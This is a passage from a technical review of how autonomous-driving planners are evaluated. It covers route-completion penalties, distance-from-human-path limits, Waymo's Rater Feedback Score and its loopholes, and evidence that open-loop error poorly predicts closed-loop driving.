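The coefficient is 0.40 for running a red light and 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that completes the route perfectly except for running one red light scores 100 / 1.4, or about 71. The 29-point loss does not depend on the car's distance from the route.

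A car that leaves the route keeps credit for the distance it has already completed. According to CARLA, entrants in earlier versions learned to end the simulation partway, because each further infraction multiplied the score by a number below one. In version 1.0, that number was 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, so a car that hit one vehicle in each quarter of the route would have had 18 points at the halfway mark and 13 at the end. Under the new formula, the same car has 21 points at halfway and 26 at the end, so it gains by continuing.

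A fixed limit can fail even as a test for wrong turns. A car that takes a service road running 10 m from the main road never reaches the 30 m limit. Waymax, a driving simulator from Waymo, adds a relative test. It counts a car as off-route if the car is too far from the nearest path on the route, or if the car is closer by a set margin to a path off the route. A car on the service road would meet the second condition almost at once.

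Another possible test is to compare the sequence of turns. *NAVIRRATOR* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) evaluates routes for an indoor robot by checking their main turns against those a person marked, ignoring small bends. A route can then be correct even if it wanders a little in a corridor, but it is wrong if it turns left where it should turn right, however neat it is otherwise.

### Distance from the human and distance from the lane edge

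Most benchmarks do not report how much room a plan leaves at the edge of the lane, so it is hard to check what a small distance from the human path means for safety. Igneczi, Horvath and colleagues (2023) report both distances for driving in curves in *Curve Trajectory Model for Human Preferred Path Planning of Automated Vehicles*. They recorded 15 people who each drove about 40 km on a two-lane road in Hungary. The drivers tended to cut the curves, moving further from the middle of the lane as the bend grew sharper.

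For each driver, Igneczi and colleagues fitted a simple model that uses the curvature of the road ahead to choose a position in the lane. They then compared the model's path with the driver's own in ten curves, ignoring speed. They also measured the smallest gap between the body of the car and the border of the lane, which was 3.70 m wide. No car followed the planned paths, so the figures exclude any steering error. These are five of the fifteen results:

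| Driver | Average distance from the human path (m) | Smallest distance to the lane border (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.627 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.084 | 0.448 |
| 12 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| 13 | 0.058 | 0 (over the border at 0.19% of points) |

Driver 8's model had the largest average distance from the human path, yet its smallest gap to the lane border was almost half a metre. Driver 13's model was closer to the human path but crossed the border. With a limit of 6 cm on average distance, Driver 13's model would pass and Driver 8's would fail. Igneczi and colleagues treat an average above 5 cm as a failure to reproduce the driver. Driver 3's model fails by that rule, although it left more room at the border than any other.

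This mismatch arises partly because one column is an average and the other is a worst case, so a brief swerve can cross the border while barely changing the average. The drivers also chose different lines. Where someone already cuts a curve close to the border, an error of a few centimetres toward the border puts the car over it, while the same error away from it adds room.

### How to choose a limit

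Benchmark developers usually set the limits themselves, often without explaining the numbers. The nuPlan documentation explains some of the benchmark's closed-loop limits. Those on acceleration and similar quantities come from recordings of expert drivers, and the car may go 0.3 m outside the drivable area because the box that represents it is slightly too large. The documentation gives no reasons for the limits of 6, 8 and 16 m around the human path. Ettinger and colleagues explain why their limits vary with speed, time and direction, but they do not derive the 1 m lateral limit from the width of a lane or a car.

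Limits for test software can have a clearer physical basis. Foretellix's *road departure checker* measures how far any part of the car is beyond the edge of the road. By default, it warns at 0.1 m and reports an error at a quarter of the car's width, which is 0.48 m for the example car. In junctions, where the edge of the road is often less clear, the limits rise to 1 m and 2 m. Users can set each limit from 0 to 5 m, so two teams using the same tool may disagree about what counts as an error.

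Any fixed limit produces a jump. With a limit of 2 m, a plan 1.99 m from the human passes and one 2.01 m away fails, though no passenger could tell the two apart. Moving the limit can also reverse a ranking. Imagine that Planner P always ends 1.5 m from the human, while Planner Q ends 0.5 m away in 80 cases out of 100 and 5 m away in the other 20:

| Limit | Planner P's miss rate | Planner Q's miss rate |
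|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100% | 20% |
| 2 m | 0% | 20% |
| 6 m | 0% | 0% |

The ranking of real planners can also change with the metric and the distance ahead. Huang and colleagues tested planners on recorded street drives, counting a hit when every sampled point of a plan was within a set distance of the human path. One planner worked out the free space from lidar data, and another was an end-to-end network. On one drive, looking 10 m ahead, the free-space planner had a larger average error than the network (0.65 m against 0.27 m) but a higher hit rate (91% against 82%). On two other drives, the free-space planner had the higher hit rate over 10 m, but the network did over 20 m.

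A score for a single tolerance limit and a single distance ahead is weak evidence that one planner is better than another. In their campus test, Huang and colleagues plotted the share of the route covered at radii from 2 to 5 m, in steps of 0.1 m. Readers can see from such a curve whether one planner's lead depends on the choice of limit.

Speed should affect the limit, but longitudinal and lateral errors need different treatment. The Waymo rule's longitudinal limit is 2 m at 11 metres per second, which is 0.18 seconds of travel, and 1 m at 1.4 metres per second, which is 0.71 seconds. The version of the rule in *ModeSeq* allows a fast car twice as much lateral error as a slow one. That makes sense for forecasting, because a fast vehicle's position is harder to predict, but it is hard to justify for a planner. The lane is no wider for a faster car, and the car has less time to correct a drift.

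All these limits around the human trajectory are also symmetrical, although the danger is often on one side. Suppose the human driver stops 1.5 m behind a lorry. A plan that ends 1.9 m further forward meets a 2 m limit, even though it puts the front of the car 0.4 m inside the lorry, while a plan that stops 2.1 m further back counts as a miss. The same problem arises sideways. If the human passes 0.6 m from a parked van on the right, a plan 0.7 m further right hits the van, while one 0.7 m further left may just leave more room. Testers could set a separate limit for each side, but they would first need to know where the lorry and the van were, and with that information they could check for a collision directly.

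## Scoring a plan against several paths rated by people

A recorded drive shows one acceptable way to handle a situation, so scoring a plan by its distance from that drive penalises the other acceptable ways. In 2025, Waymo introduced the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) to address this problem, first in a competition that spring and then in a paper in October. RFS compares a plan with three trajectories that people have graded from 0 to 10 and scores it according to which of them it resembles. Xu and colleagues designed it for rare and difficult situations, where a driver may have several reasonable options. They rejected collision-based scores such as NAVSIM's for this purpose, partly because those need the exact position of every hazard, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds.

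### Rare situations, graded by hand

The score is part of the WOD-E2E dataset, which has 4,021 recorded 20-second segments, split into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. They cover 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and animals or debris on the road. About 30% involve turns and 10% lane changes, and the straight driving includes emergency braking and swerving. A planner that continues at its current speed should therefore do much worse here than on nuScenes.

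Xu and colleagues searched Waymo's driving logs for these situations using fixed rules and a language model. In a trial on 6.39 million miles, the search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the selection and kept 30% of it, or about 0.03% of all the driving. Waymo's competition page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003%, but the trial's numbers support 0.03%.

In each segment, raters grade three trajectories that start at the critical moment. The two alternatives to the best one should show different behaviour and may be worse. Raters can replay the scene to see how each trajectory would have fitted with what the other road users did. Every trajectory starts with 10 points, and raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more for several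 faults at once.

This system can give very different faults the same grade. A trajectory whose only fault is one near-miss keeps 8 points, and so does one that brakes unnecessarily and makes poor progress. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for safe and feasible driving, but a trajectory with two safety or legal faults can still score 6 if the rater makes no extra deduction.

Raters pick a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for example by starting to brake, to avoid a bias from its earlier motion. Planners receive the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, so this choice of frame may also give them a hint about the right response before they analyse any images.

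### How the score works

At 3 and 5 seconds, each rated trajectory has a rectangular trust region around it. A plan inside the region gets the trajectory's full rating. These are the limits at 11 metres per second or more:

| Time ahead | Lateral limit (m) | Longitudinal limit (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 s | 1.8 | 7.2 |

The limits depend on the speed at the start of the rated trajectory. At lower speeds, they shrink by the same factor as in Waymo's miss rule, down to half their size below 1.4 metres per second. The lateral limits also match the miss rule, but the longitudinal ones are twice as large. Waymo says it relaxed them because depth estimates from cameras are uncertain. That is a reason to be lenient with planners that work from images, but it doesn't make the extra distance safer.

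Outside the region, the rating falls off steeply. For a trajectory with rating s,

d = max(longitudinal error / longitudinal limit, lateral error / lateral limit)

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

A plan at twice the limit gets a tenth of the rating. The final score is the average of the plan's best score against the three trajectories at 3 seconds and its best at 5 seconds, with a minimum of 4.

Suppose a car is travelling at 6.2 metres per second, and raters gave one trajectory 8 points. The other two are too far from the plan to affect its score. The speed factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × (6.2 − 1.4) / 9.6 = 0.75, so the lateral limit at 3 seconds is 0.75 m. A plan that is 1.125 m too far left then has d = 1.5 and scores 8 × 0.1^0.5, or about 2.5. If the plan is back inside the region at 5 seconds, it scores 8 there and its RFS is about 5.3.

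The score falls from full marks to the minimum over a short distance. If a plan is equally far outside the region at both moments, a rating of 10 drops to the minimum of 4 at 1.4 times the limit. For a fast car at 5 seconds, a plan gets full marks if it is up to 1.8 m off sideways and the minimum score from 2.5 m.

Published descriptions of the rule differ in ways that affect the results. *NTR* (2026), which presents a planner, applies the minimum of 4 separately at each moment, so the plan above would score 6.0 instead of 5.3. Like the competition page, it also uses the rating of the closest trajectory, whereas Xu and colleagues use whichever trajectory gives the best score. Suppose that after 5 seconds a trajectory rated 10 has gone 40 m and one rated 4 has gone 46 m. At high speed, a plan that has gone 45 m is inside both regions, so it scores 10 by the best-score rule and 4 by the closest-trajectory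 rule.

*Outcome-Guided Distillation* (2026) adjusts the region for the car's speed when the check is made instead of its speed at the start, which would halve the limits for a car that has braked to a stop.

The most detailed account is in the supplement to *SUV* (2026), a paper on a planner that predicts future video. In this version, the minimum score of 4 applies only if no single rated trajectory has the plan inside its region at both moments. A plan that closely follows a trajectory rated 2 scores 2, while one that is nowhere near any rated trajectory scores 4. A planner can therefore score higher with a manoeuvre nobody rated than by copying one that raters judged to be bad.

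The benchmark averages the scores within each category, then averages the 11 category means to get the final score. It breaks ties by ADE, measured from the highest-rated trajectory.

### Does a higher score mean better driving?

Xu and colleagues first tested the score on a simple planner built from Google's Gemini model, to which they added features that should help in unusual situations. The original planner scored 7.14. Training on WOD-E2E raised this to 7.22, using images from more cameras raised it to 7.30, and generating several plans at test time raised it to 7.39. They expected this order, but they had no independent measurement showing that each version drove better than the last.

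They also plotted RFS against ADE for 19 planners submitted to the leaderboard and found only a mild link between them. WayNet had one of the best ADEs, at 2.8 m, but a much lower RFS than most. The same kind of disagreement appears in the hidden-test results that *SUV*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, and *SWIFT* (2026) report:

| Planner | ADE over 5 s (m) | RFS |
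|---|---|---|
| HMVLM | 3.07 | 7.74 |
| AutoVLA | 2.96 | 7.56 |
| SUV | 2.90 | 7.94 |
| IRL-VLA | 2.82 | 7.89 |
| Poutine | 2.74 | 7.99 |
| SWIFT | 2.60 | 8.01 |

HMVLM has the largest ADE but scores higher than AutoVLA on RFS. SUV likewise has a larger ADE than IRL-VLA but a higher RFS. RFS therefore measures something different from ADE, though these results don't show which metric better reflects good driving.

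In a 2026 supplement, Xu and colleagues compared RFS and ADE with the results of simulated driving. They made a simulated car follow the rated trajectories in Waymax while other road users reacted to it, and measured collisions, progress, and whether the car left the road or its route. The trajectory with the best RFS also did best on these measurements 82% of the time, compared with 51% for ADE. If each choice was between three trajectories, guessing would have identified the best one a third of the time.

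Xu and colleagues conclude that RFS is a reliable proxy for safety in closed-loop driving. Their result is good evidence that the raters' judgement is sound. But the car followed trajectories that people had already graded, so the experiment did not test the size of the trust regions or the minimum score of 4, which affect the scores of the new trajectories that a real planner produces.

RFS can also show a weakness that doesn't appear in measurements of distance from the recorded drive. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, generated up to 128 plans per scene with each of four planners and kept each planner's highest-scoring plan. Even then, every planner's average stayed below 8.13, the score of the recorded drive. The planners had learned from one recorded trajectory per scene, and their plans were nearly all small variations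 on it. When Lu and colleagues made their own planner try eight kinds of manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or slowing down, its best plans averaged 9.14. A real car can't choose plans this way because it has no ratings, but the test shows that better plans existed and that the other planners didn't generate them.

### The latest results

Waymo's first competition using the score ran from 31 March to 22 May 2025 (Waymo, 2025). Waymo's *Challenges* lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard is still open. The test ratings are secret, and each entrant can submit up to six times every 30 days.

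Progress on the hidden test has been slow. Poutine, from 2025, scored 7.99. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported the highest published score so far, 8.135, in October. Its method adds a controller to an existing model, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before planning. The controller adjusts how strongly that reasoning influences the plan. The previous best was 8.079, and the ten best earlier methods in the paper's comparison scored between 7.84 and 8.08. In November, *SWIFT* reported 8.005, and *NativeDrive* (2026) reported 7.86, the highest in its comparison for a planner trained without reinforcement learning.

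Scores tend to be higher on the validation set, whose ratings are public. SWIFT scored 8.27 there, and Seo and Joa's system scored 8.30 on the 358 validation frames they had held back from training. Both scores are above the recorded drive's 8.13, but that is weak evidence that the systems drive better. The recorded drive's score also depends on how closely it matches the rated trajectories, and Waymo's recordings include both autonomous and manual driving.

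### Full marks for a dangerous plan

The trust regions are often wider than the space the car has. The example car has 0.8 m to spare on each side of its lane. At 11 m/s or more, a plan can put the car 1.8 m off-centre after 5 seconds, a metre over the line, and still get the same rating as a trajectory in the middle of the lane. The 5-second limit shrinks at lower speeds, but only to 0.9 m, which still lets the car cross the line. The 3-second limit is stricter, but it keeps the car inside its lane only at speeds below about 7 m/s.

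The longitudinal limits allow even larger errors. Suppose a car is travelling at 11 metres per second, and the trajectory rated 10 stops 3 m before a pedestrian crossing. A plan that stops 7 m further on puts the front of the car 4 m past the near edge of the crossing, but it is still inside the region at 5 seconds. If it is also within 4 m of the trajectory at 3 seconds, it scores 10. Under the best-score rule, it would still get that score if the raters had given 2 points to a trajectory that stopped in the same place.

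The score also doesn't measure what happens between the two moments. Suppose there is a heavy box in the road 2 seconds ahead, and the best trajectory steers around it and returns to the lane. A plan that goes straight through the box can be in the right place at 3 and 5 seconds and get full marks. Debris in the road is one of the dataset's 11 categories, so the benchmark ought to catch this sort of mistake.

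The minimum score of 4 limits the penalty for serious errors. Xu and colleagues show a scene in which all three rated trajectories turn left and the planner turns right and still gets a 4. A planner also gets a 4 for going straight where every rated trajectory turns right. If the scenes were spread evenly over the categories, a planner that drove perfectly in four out of five and turned the wrong way in the fifth would average 8.8, well above the current record. One such mistake in a hundred scenes would lower its average by only 0.06 points, about the same as the gap between the two best published methods.

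Xu and colleagues don't explain why they chose 4. One argument for a minimum is that a plan far from all three trajectories has no rating but might still be good. For example, the raters might have graded a trajectory that stops behind a parked van, one that passes it at speed and one that brakes too hard. A plan to creep past the van could be the most sensible and still score 4. But 4 is too low for a good plan and too high for a wrong turn, and readers can't tell from the score alone which of them received it.

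Having three trajectories only partly solves this problem, because the two alternatives may be deliberately poor, and many of the lowest-ranked trajectories are rated below 6. When only one trajectory is good, a planner has to stay close to it to score well, so the test again compares the plan with a single path. This is still better than assuming that the recorded driver was right, because a person has judged the path to be good.

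### Would other raters agree?

The score also depends on how consistently people grade. Xu and colleagues describe their raters as trained and their procedure as rigorous, but neither their paper nor its supplement reports how often two raters gave the same trajectory the same grade. For comparison, *WorldLens* (2025), which had people score computer-generated driving videos, split ten annotators into two groups that each scored every video separately. When the two groups' scores diverged, the video was scored again.

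Tests of other driving scores offer little help. *DriveJudge* (2026) measures how often a score ranks two trajectories in the same order as people do, using 862 pairs that GPT-4 labelled and people verified. Its developers removed the pairs with no clear preference, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out the cases where people are most likely to disagree.

Random differences between raters may not matter much for the leaderboard. If each grade were off by about a point, the average over 1,505 test segments would be off by roughly 0.03, and part of that error would be the same for every planner. But preferences that the raters share don't average out. Waymo's raters deduct points for overly conservative braking and for hesitation, so they consistently give lower scores to a planner that takes more care than they think necessary. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a cyclist approaches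 from the left, and the planner loses points because it is much slower than the trajectory rated 10. Other raters might not have considered its caution excessive.

### Planners that train on the score

Developers now use RFS to train planners as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a planner proposes trajectories, receives a reward for each, and adjusts towards those with higher rewards. Poutine's developers used RFS as the reward, while AutoVLA's used ADE. Xu and colleagues think this difference is the main reason reinforcement learning improved Poutine more than AutoVLA, although the two planners also learned from different data.

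Training a planner on rated scenes can fit it to those particular scenes. Lu and colleagues trained planners on 338 of the validation sequences with public ratings and kept 100 for testing. Their own planner's score rose from 7.70 to 8.21 on the held-out sequences and from 7.37 to 8.63 on the full set, which included the training sequences. Another planner, Curious-VLA, gained 1.33 points on the full set but only 0.15 on the held-out sequences, so almost all of its improvement was specific to scenes whose ratings it had seen. A validation score therefore means little unless the developers say which scenes they used in training.

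A planner can also learn to exploit the scoring rule. Lu and colleagues point out that it can drift between the 3-second and 5-second marks without losing points, and that it can aim for whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match. Their training reward therefore checks the plan every second and combines all three trajectories, with more weight on the higher-rated ones, instead of taking the best match. They still report the standard RFS because other results use it, so anyone who trains on the unmodified score can still benefit from both loopholes.

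Even the highest published result involves some fitting to the score. Seo and Joa trained their controller on 120 validation frames with public ratings, but on held-out frames it raised the model's score by only 0.07 points from 8.24. They also tested a version of their method in closed-loop simulation, training the controller on distance from the recorded drive instead of on RFS. The car completed 262 of 300 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision, up from 252. The leaderboard has no closed-loop test because realistic sensor simulation required too many resources for Xu and colleagues to include. In their survey, Yang and colleagues class RFS with the other open-loop scores as an auxiliary indicator of driving quality and look to closed-loop tests for stronger evidence.

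## Whether staying close to the human path predicts good driving

Rated trajectories give a better reference than a single recorded drive, but the test is still open-loop. Anyone who takes a small deviation from the human's path as a sign of safe driving relies on five premises:

1. The human's path was safe.
2. A path close to a safe path is also safe.
3. The average deviation reflects the errors that matter.
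4. The car will meet the situations in the recording.
5. The recordings contain the dangerous situations.

Each of these assumptions is partly true. The weakest is that the car will meet the same situations as in the recording, since the car's own errors change where it goes next.

### Safe paths and paths near them

Nearly all recorded driving is uneventful, so the human's path was usually safe in the traffic the human met, but it may not be safe in different traffic. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded human drives in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from sensor recordings. The replays scored 0.88 out of 1 without added traffic and 0.15 with it. This is an extreme case, because in a quarter of HUGSIM's scenarios one of the added vehicles is made to steer into the car. But ordinary traffic varies too, and a gap that was open for the human may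 have closed by the time the car arrives.

A path near a safe one can also be dangerous, as in the earlier example of the parked van. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) adds that lane changes to the left and to the right can have the same L2 error, even if there is a vehicle alongside on one side.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where plans were closer to the human path in the worse drives. When VaVAM, a planner built on a video-generating network, drove in HUGSIM, its plans were a median of 1.2 m from the human path in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in drives that it completed. Speed may explain part of the difference, because plans made on slow, crowded streets cover less ground and so tend to have smaller errors.

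Despite these examples, a car with no error would be exactly where the human was at every moment, and in the same traffic it would be just as safe. Small enough deviations are therefore safe wherever the human left some room. The example car in the middle of an empty lane has 0.8 m of room on each side. Both of VaVAM's medians are larger than that, so they provide little evidence about deviations of 10 or 20 cm.

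### What an average leaves out

Zhang and colleagues also showed that average error can be a poor measure of whether a car can follow a plan. They wrote a program that keeps a plan's endpoint and smooths the positions before it, then tested it on 34 scenes. Smoothing brought VaVAM's plans 3 cm closer to the human path on average and raised its closed-loop score from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. It moved UniAD's plans 3 cm further from the human path, yet UniAD's score also rose, from 27.8 to 37.3.

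The smoothing helped because 44% of VaVAM's planned positions and 16% of UniAD's had required acceleration or turning beyond the simulator's limits, and none did afterwards. FDE did not reflect this improvement because the smoothing left the endpoints unchanged.

Kim and Kong (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that plans can also jump from one moment to the next while the average error stays small. If successive plans alternate between 0.2 m left and 0.2 m right of the human path, the average error is the same as if every plan lay 0.2 m to the left, but the car swerves.

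In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of averaging steering error to see whether a better average would predict driving success. They trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator, using between 12 minutes and 80 hours of driving data, and saved copies of each during training. They then measured the correlation between the networks' steering errors on recorded drives and the share of trips they completed in an unfamiliar town. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors predicted success perfectly, and 0 that they did not help predict it.

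Among the better half of the networks, mean squared error had a correlation of only 0.39. Two networks with the same error of 0.0066 completed 4% and 56% of their trips. The correlation was higher, at 0.61, for mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes. It was 0.64 for the number of times the steering differed noticeably from the expert's, relative to the size of the turn. In 12 comparisons between a few similar networks, the best driver had the best score on this last measure 10 times and on mean squared error 6 times, while guessing would be right about 4 times.

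Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Such a brief mistake hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

The 2018 figures measure errors in steering angle rather than position. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) reports that position errors predict closed-loop success better than errors in steering or acceleration alone, so the 2018 figures may understate how well displacement error predicts driving success.

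Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison on harder routes and included position errors. They tested 82 versions of TransFuser, a network that plans from camera and lidar data, on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The relative steering measure that had worked well in 2018 had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score. FDE did slightly better, but no existing error measure exceeded 0.61.

Their own measure reached 0.69. It gives more weight to errors made when the network is uncertain. They detect uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and checking how much the output varies. They also tuned how the measure combines several kinds of error, an advantage the older measures lacked. In a test with a small remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, a plain average of steering and throttle errors predicted the driving score better than the weighted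 version.

A better average can therefore recover some of the missing information. But even an ideal one covers only the moments in the recording.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a network has learned to drive from people who kept to the middle of their lane. It makes a small mistake, and the car moves slightly to the left. The next camera image shows the road from a position that few of those drivers were ever in. Because the network was trained on few such images, its next plan is likely to be a little worse, and the car moves further left. This repeats until the car is somewhere none of those drivers went, and the network has no example of how to get back.

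Distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in training and those in use. Researchers call the resulting growth of errors compounding error.

A simple model shows how much depends on what a planner does when it is off centre. Suppose it makes a new plan every second, and each plan adds a fresh error of 0.1 m to the left. It also multiplies the existing offset by a factor k. After n seconds,

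offset = 0.1 × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) metres

If k is 0.5, the planner removes half of any offset each second. If k is 1, it doesn't correct the offset, as in the earlier example of steady drift. If k is 1.3, it increases the offset by 30% each second.

| Planner | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes half the offset (k = 0.5) | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.18 m | 0.19 m | 0.19 m | 0.20 m |
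| Leaves the offset alone (k = 1) | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.30 m | 0.40 m | 0.50 m | 0.80 m |
| Makes the offset worse (k = 1.3) | 0.10 m | 0.23 m | 0.40 m | 0.62 m | 0.90 m | 2.39 m |

With k at 0.5, the example car stays within 0.2 m of the middle of its lane. With k at 1.3, its side crosses the line within 5 seconds, and after 8 seconds most of the car is in the next lane. Yet all three planners have the same open-loop error of 0.1 m at one second, because k has no effect on a plan that starts in the middle of the lane.

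If the planners started 0.5 m off centre, they would be 0.35, 0.60 and 0.75 m off after one second, so the test would distinguish them. Codevilla and colleagues did something similar when they added recordings in which the expert's steering had been disturbed, and the correlation between mean squared error and success rose from 0.39 to 0.54. When they also used images from cameras facing 30 degrees to either side, it rose to 0.77. Only the test situations changed, not the networks or the formula, which is strong evidence that ordinary recordings leave out much of what separates good planners from bad ones.

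### Why a planner may extend its own mistakes

Planners without camera input can get low L2 errors on nuScenes because the human driver's recent motion predicts the next few seconds well. When the planner is driving, the recent motion includes its own mistakes, so if the car is drifting left, continuing that motion makes it drift further left.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on nuPlan. A small network that received only the car's current motion scored 69 out of 100 in open loop and 51 in closed loop with reactive traffic. Adding the previous two seconds of motion raised the open-loop score to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score to 38. When the network also received the lane's centreline, the motion history no longer affected the closed-loop score, presumably because the planner then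 had a line to steer back to.

They also compared a range of planners on 1,118 recorded scenarios. nuPlan's closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort and a safe distance from other vehicles, and usually falls to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
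| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human drive | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Apart from the hybrid, the three planners that scored above 80 in open loop had the worst closed-loop results. PlanCNN, which had the best closed-loop results among the learned planners, receives no data on the car's own motion.

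The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old, follows the middle of the lane and adjusts the car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Its open-loop score is low because it often differs from the human driver in harmless ways. In one scenario, it took a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open planned to follow the human's lane, but it compounded its own errors and left the road.

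PDM-Closed improves on IDM by simulating 15 plans, with different speeds and positions in the lane, and picking the one that scores best. Its scoring criteria are very similar to the benchmark's, so its lead may be somewhat inflated. In the reactive test, the other vehicles also follow IDM, which may favor rule-based planners. But neither point explains why plain IDM beat every learned planner in replayed traffic.

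The hybrid shows most clearly that one score can change greatly without the other. It uses PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and adds learned adjustments to the rest. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the adjustments didn't change how the car drove, but they doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84.

### Leading models that fail at turns

Newer learned planners also do much worse once they are driving. For *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues tested six published models on 269 turns collected from three simulators that reconstruct real streets: HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey (not the localisation dataset of that name). Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks four-second plans for collisions and progress instead of measuring their distance from the human's path. NAVSIM still starts each plan at or near a position the human reached. On its turns,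 86–95% of the four models' plans succeeded.

When the same four models drove, they completed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. The average for all six was 36%. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100% of the time. In most failures, the car left the road, hit something beside it, stalled or did not take the turn. Only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles.

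The models could plan these turns from the human's position. Inside junctions on AlpaSim, a model called garage strayed more than half a metre to the side of the human path, measured two seconds ahead, in only 2–3% of plans made from recorded positions, compared with 12% when it was driving.

Gao and colleagues started the car from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds before each HUGSIM turn to find out where the turns went wrong. The models corrected most of these differences on the approach. Ten metres before the junction, a drive that would fail usually looked much like one that would succeed. The two began to differ inside the junction, where the failing car pointed slightly the wrong way and corrected too little.

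Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction, on turns that three models normally passed. This made the models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns, each on only one side. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm made them fail 1 of 176. In the second, they took 71 failed turns and rotated each new plan to cancel the car's heading error. That rescued 36 of the turns, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3.

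On AlpaSim, the median correction was 0.7 degrees, which moves the end of a 20-metre plan by 24 cm. An error of that size could easily go unnoticed in an L2 score averaged over thousands of plans, but repeating it several times in a junction can take the car off the road.

On Odyssey, four of the models (including one trained by Gao and colleagues) passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns of similar length. This changes the usual account of compounding error, because the models did not simply get steadily worse as they drove. In the simple model above, k seems to be below 1 on a straight road and above 1 in some junctions, so a planner can recover well for kilometres and still fail at the next turn.

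### Teaching a planner to recover

Developers can make the premise more realistic by training a planner on situations its own errors produce. According to Guan and colleagues, ChauffeurNet, an early example, learned from artificially disturbed trajectories. In dataset aggregation, a more direct method, developers let the planner drive and then train it on what it should have done at each position it reached.

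Gao and colleagues applied this method to openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that keeps a car in its lane but cannot turn at junctions. Training on human recordings raised its success rate on AlpaSim turns from 19% to 51%. Further training on positions it had reached on its own raised the rate to 76%. It also improved to 56% on Odyssey and 47% on HUGSIM, the two simulators it had not trained on.

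Training on artificial disturbances helped less. After extra training on recovering from pushes, the planner recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained for equally long on the old data. But it did not pass more ordinary turns on any of the simulators. Recovering from a push evidently takes a different skill from recovering from one's own mistake, so a test that displaces the car artificially may also give too favourable a result.

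Once the car leaves the recorded path, the human drive may not be the right standard. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Lao Siji*, a companion study of openpilot, that the recording then describes a different position and time, with the traffic at a different stage. If the car reaches a junction two seconds after the human did, matching the human's position at each moment would mean rushing to catch up, perhaps into a gap that no longer exists.

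### Ordinary driving and rare danger

A recording can test how a system responds to danger only if it includes dangerous situations, and Aich and colleagues point out that ordinary datasets contain very few near-collisions or pedestrians suddenly crossing the road. An average can also hide poor performance on turns, as it does on nuScenes. In a test on real dashboard-camera videos, Codevilla and colleagues found that the best and worst of three networks chose the right action 90.4% and 90.0% of the time on straight roads, but only 51% and 32% of the time on turns.

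Simulated emergencies can reveal much larger failures. *LaWanle* cites a test with stopped, oncoming and crossing vehicles in which UniAD collided in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%. On nuScenes, the L2 errors of these two planners differed by a few centimetres.

Testers can answer this objection by searching for rare events, as Waymo did for WOD-E2E. That improves the data, but the test still starts from the human's position and speed. If the human slowed down before a child ran into the road, the test will not show that the planner would have been going too fast to stop.

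### Evidence that lower error means better driving

The best evidence on the other side comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks of the same basic design on 447,000 hours of manual driving. The largest had 118 million parameters, about 130 times as many as the smallest. As the researchers used more computing power, the networks' error in predicting recorded movements and their displacement error both fell steadily.

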